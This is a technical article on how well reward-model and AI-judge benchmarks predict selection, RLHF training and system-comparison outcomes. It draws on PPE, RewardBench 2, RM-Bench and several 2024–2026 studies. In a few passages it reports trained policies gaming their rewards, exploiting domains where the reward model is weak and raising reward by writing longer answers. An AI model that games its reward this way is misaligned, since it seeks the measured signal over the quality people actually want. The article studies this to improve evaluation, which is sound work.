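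PPE makes this kind of test possible for other reward models. For each of 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, collected 32 responses from a single language model. They plotted how often the top-scoring response was correct as the number of candidates grew from 1 to 32. On a coding test, many reward models' picks got worse as candidates were added. The highest point on such a curve doesn't show this decline, so a developer should check the accuracy at the number of candidates the application will use.

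Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, analyse the trade-off mathematically. They measure a reward model by its pairwise error, ε, which is its average error on pairs of responses drawn at random from the language model that will write the candidates. The error on a pair is 1 if the reward model reverses the true preference, and ½ if it ties two responses of different quality or separates two of equal quality. If the true preferences contain no ties, ε is 1 minus pairwise accuracy, counting the reward model's ties as half correct.

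Sriraman and Block compare best-of-N sampling with an ideal language model. They prove that its shortfall in win rate is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$N\,\varepsilon\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\;+\;\text{a term that shrinks as } N \text{ grows}$$

The first term reflects the reward model's mistakes. It grows with N because best-of-N sampling can make a response up to N times as likely as it would be in a single draw. The second term covers the risk that none of the N samples is as good as what the ideal model would write. Sriraman and Block also prove that, with a well-chosen N, no other way of selecting from the samples has a much better worst-case guarantee.

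This gives pairwise accuracy a theoretical role in selection, provided the pairs come from the application's language model, but the guarantee is loose. With ε at 10% and N at 16, the first term is about 3.7 before the constant, while a win rate can't fall short by more than 1. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that returns a random response from the top-scoring fraction, such as the top eight of 64. Its error term depends on the fraction and doesn't grow with the number of samples.

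Some applications also need a signal of when a pick is unreliable, for example to decide when to draw more samples. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) turns the four scores for each RewardBench 2 prompt into probabilities and measures calibration error, the gap between those probabilities and how often the top response is correct. Well-calibrated reward models tended to be accurate too, but the correlation was imperfect, so calibration can't be inferred from accuracy alone.

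### Supplying rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses more than the top score. Each update tends to make the language model being trained, called the policy, more likely to write responses with above-average rewards and less likely to write the others. A mistake anywhere in the ranking can therefore affect an update, so pairwise accuracy on the policy's own responses is the closest match for this job. JudgeBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 instead use fixed responses, mostly from other language models.

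Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each run from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, training data includes the Tulu set | 9 | 49.8–68.5% | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu base, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1% | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct base | 3 | 69.5–72.6% | 54.5–56.4 |
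| Weak controls | 3 | 6.1–41.4% | 38.0–56.4 |

The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but their policies differ by only 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5%. RewardBench 2 could identify the very bad reward models but couldn't rank the decent ones. The method may explain part of the levelling off, since Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint they found for each reward model over various training settings. This would hide any decline in a policy that improves at first and then gets worse.

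The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores, yet their policies improved by at most 2.3 points. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model's base model should have the same lineage as the policy. The two reward models trained only on Skywork data had the right base, but their training prompts were unlike those in the PPO runs, and they also did worse than the first nine. These five mismatched models produce the negative correlations in the earlier table. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own base model with a high-scoring reward model's recipe instead of using its downloaded weights.

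Liu and colleagues report a more encouraging result for RM-Bench, on weaker evidence. They used four Tulu 2.5 reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, and the policies that other researchers had trained with them using PPO. RM-Bench scores correlated at 0.55 with the policies' results on maths, coding and safety tests (*p* = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for the first RewardBench (*p* = 0.51). Those *p*-values imply about 12 data points, which fits four reward models measured on three kinds of task. Points from the same model aren't independent, and even 12 independent points couldn't establish that 0.55 is better than 0.21. Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy for maths and safety but normal accuracy for code, reasoning that code varies less in style.

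Their evidence that hard accuracy reduces style bias comes from the same four reward models. Those with higher hard accuracy in chat produced policies whose Arena-Hard scores held up better after a correction for length and Markdown.

### Testing metrics against real training runs

PPE is the only one of these benchmarks whose designers chose among metrics by training language models and asking people to compare the results. Frick and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored them. For each reward model, they paired the highest-scoring response, as the chosen one, with another from a randomly drawn rank, as the rejected one. They then trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with DPO and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where they collected 12,190 votes.

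The best copy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, had an Arena score of 1216, and the worst had 1172. At that gap, the best copy would win about 56% of votes against the worst. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original Llama, but the differences were within the margin of error.

Frick and colleagues measured a dozen properties of each reward model and checked which predicted the Arena scores. Pairwise accuracy on human votes was the best predictor. A reward model's ability to rank 20 existing language models had almost no correlation with the scores. Accuracy on questions with checkable answers was less predictive than accuracy on human votes, but its correlation didn't change when the researchers corrected the Arena scores for style. The correlation for human votes fell slightly after the correction.

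A reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt was more informative than its average accuracy, and using it raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak.

All these figures are uncertain because they come from only nine reward models. Recalculating from the published scores on hard prompts gives a correlation of 0.71 between accuracy and the Arena scores, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. Much of that correlation depends on the two Athene reward models, which lead on both measures and which four of the paper's authors helped develop. Without those two models, the correlation is 0.28.

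Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome, but Frick and colleagues had picked the nine models partly for their high scores on it. Choosing models from a narrow range of scores tends to weaken any correlation. The experiment also partly tests selection, because DPO trains on a fixed set of responses and each chosen response here was the best of 16. Frick and colleagues warn that results with PPO may differ.

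Later studies also find weak links between accuracy and training results. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better policy. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, rewards rose mainly because the policy's answers got longer. With a 72-billion-parameter one, answer length stayed much more stable and the policy did better on Arena-Hard. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models respect individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. Those values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, which would make them very imprecise.

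For AI judges that supply rewards, *R-Align* (2026) found correlations between 0.22 and 0.38 on three benchmarks. On one of them, HelpSteer3, every judge's accuracy was between 73% and 76%, which left little variation to correlate. A score that also included a check of the judge's written reasons had a correlation of 0.947 on the same benchmark.

### Why an accurate reward model can train badly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the speed of training also depends on the distances between them. Reward variance is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's responses to one prompt. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a set amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance raised to the power −1/3.

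Suppose a policy writes two responses equally often. One reward model scores them 0 and 1, a variance of 0.25, and another scores them 0.50 and 0.52, a variance of 0.0001. Both rank the pair correctly, so any benchmark would treat the two models alike. If every prompt were like this one, the minimum training time under the second model would be about 14 times as long. Developers do normalise scores, and multiplying all the second model's scores by a constant would fix this example, but that doesn't help when a reward model's scores vary widely across responses in general and are nearly equal for the ones this policy writes.

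Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Razin and colleagues prove that the best reward model for one policy can be a poor choice for another. In their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a reward model sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward, because the reward model produced more variance. Reward variance does not affect best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. This difference may help explain why the Llama-based reward models did well at selection and badly in PPO, though Malik and colleagues did not measure the models' reward variance.

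Some mistakes also matter more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong score usually does little harm if the policy hardly ever writes the response, or if the score is below the policy's average and the response isn't one of the best. A wrong score can even help. In the simplest version of their model, the policy's preference for a response grows at a rate equal to the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average.

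Suppose the policy writes a mediocre answer worth 0.5 60% of the time, an excellent answer worth 1 1% of the time, and worthless answers otherwise. The average reward is 0.31. The preference for each answer grows at its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. That is 0.6 × 0.19 = 0.114 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.0069 for the excellent one, so training at first mainly favours the mediocre answer. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average drops to 0.01. The preference for the excellent answer then grows at 0.0099, while the preference for the mediocre one shrinks. A benchmark that pairs the mediocre answer with a worthless one would count this mistake as a failure, even though it helps training.

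Shang and colleagues built versions of accuracy that weight mistakes by the harm they do to a given policy. With Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these versions usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. Calculating them also requires samples from the policy, and a public leaderboard can't include samples from every developer's policy. A short trial run with the intended policy is still the most direct test.

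### Comparing systems

To compare two systems, a judge reads both systems' responses to many prompts, and the share of wins decides which is better. Individual mistakes matter less here because they can cancel out. Suppose system A's response is truly better on a share *q* of prompts, and the judge is right with probability *a* whichever system deserves to win. The judge will report that A wins on a share

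$$w=\frac{1}{2}+(2a-1)\left(q-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If *a* is above 50%, *w* is on the same side of 50% as *q*, so even an inaccurate judge finds the better system given enough prompts. With *q* at 60% and *a* at 56.6%, A wins 51.3% of the comparisons. Shrinking the 95% margin of error to the size of that 1.3-point lead over 50% would take about 5,500 prompts, compared with about 100 for a perfect judge, which would show a 10-point lead.

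Mistakes that favour one system don't cancel out. If system A gives the better response on 60% of prompts, and a judge is right on 80% of prompts but every mistake favours system B, A's measured win rate falls to 40% and the ranking is reversed. More prompts would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

PPE's data contain both kinds of judge. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a web article about the benchmark by Frick, Li and colleagues, suggests using accuracy for tasks that rank individual responses and rank correlation for tasks that rank models. The table uses their results on hard prompts. Its last column gives the share of system pairs that the judge could separate with confidence.

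| Judge or reward model | Agreement with individual votes | Rank correlation with the human ranking of 20 systems | Pairs of systems separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro 002, Arena-Hard prompt | 65.7% | 0.97 | 83.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 69.5% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 62.0% | 0.65 | 75.3% |
| NaiveVerbosityModel, a length-based baseline | 59.8% | 0.34 | 76.3% |

Skywork's reward model agreed with fewer votes than the length-based baseline did, yet its ranking of the systems was nearly as good as Gemini's. Its mistakes must have been spread fairly evenly across the systems. It separated fewer pairs of systems than the baseline did, but the baseline often put pairs in the wrong order because some systems consistently write longer answers than others. Even the best judges agree with fewer than 70% of the votes, partly because people differ in what they prefer.

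A high correlation across 20 systems of varied strength doesn't guarantee that a judge can order two close rivals. The judge may also be biased towards particular systems. When Malik and colleagues had reward models score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, the reward models slightly favoured responses from their own base model's family. JudgeBench can't reveal this bias because both responses in each pair come from the same model. Low hard accuracy on RM-Bench, however, can indicate that a judge would favour systems with long, formatted answers.

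For estimating a win rate with an AI judge, averaging the verdicts from both presentation orders is more suitable than position-consistent accuracy, because averaging cancels position bias. More prompts can make up for the verdicts that contradict each other when the order is swapped.

The table matches each job to the closest format. Its chance levels assume no ties.

| Job | Closest format | Chance level | Extra figures to report |
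|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting one response | Best of N, with the application's own N and language model | 25% with one correct response in four; in general, the share of candidates that are correct | Accuracy as N grows, calibration error, tie rate |
| Supplying rewards | Pairs of the policy's own responses | 50% for a reward model; 25% for a coin-flipping AI judge that must be right in both orders | Reward variance, score in the weakest domain, easy and hard accuracy, response length during a trial run |
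| Comparing systems | Pairs of the systems' responses, averaged over both orders | 50% on pairs; 0 for rank correlation | Rank correlation with human votes, error rate for each system, share of verdicts that order changes |
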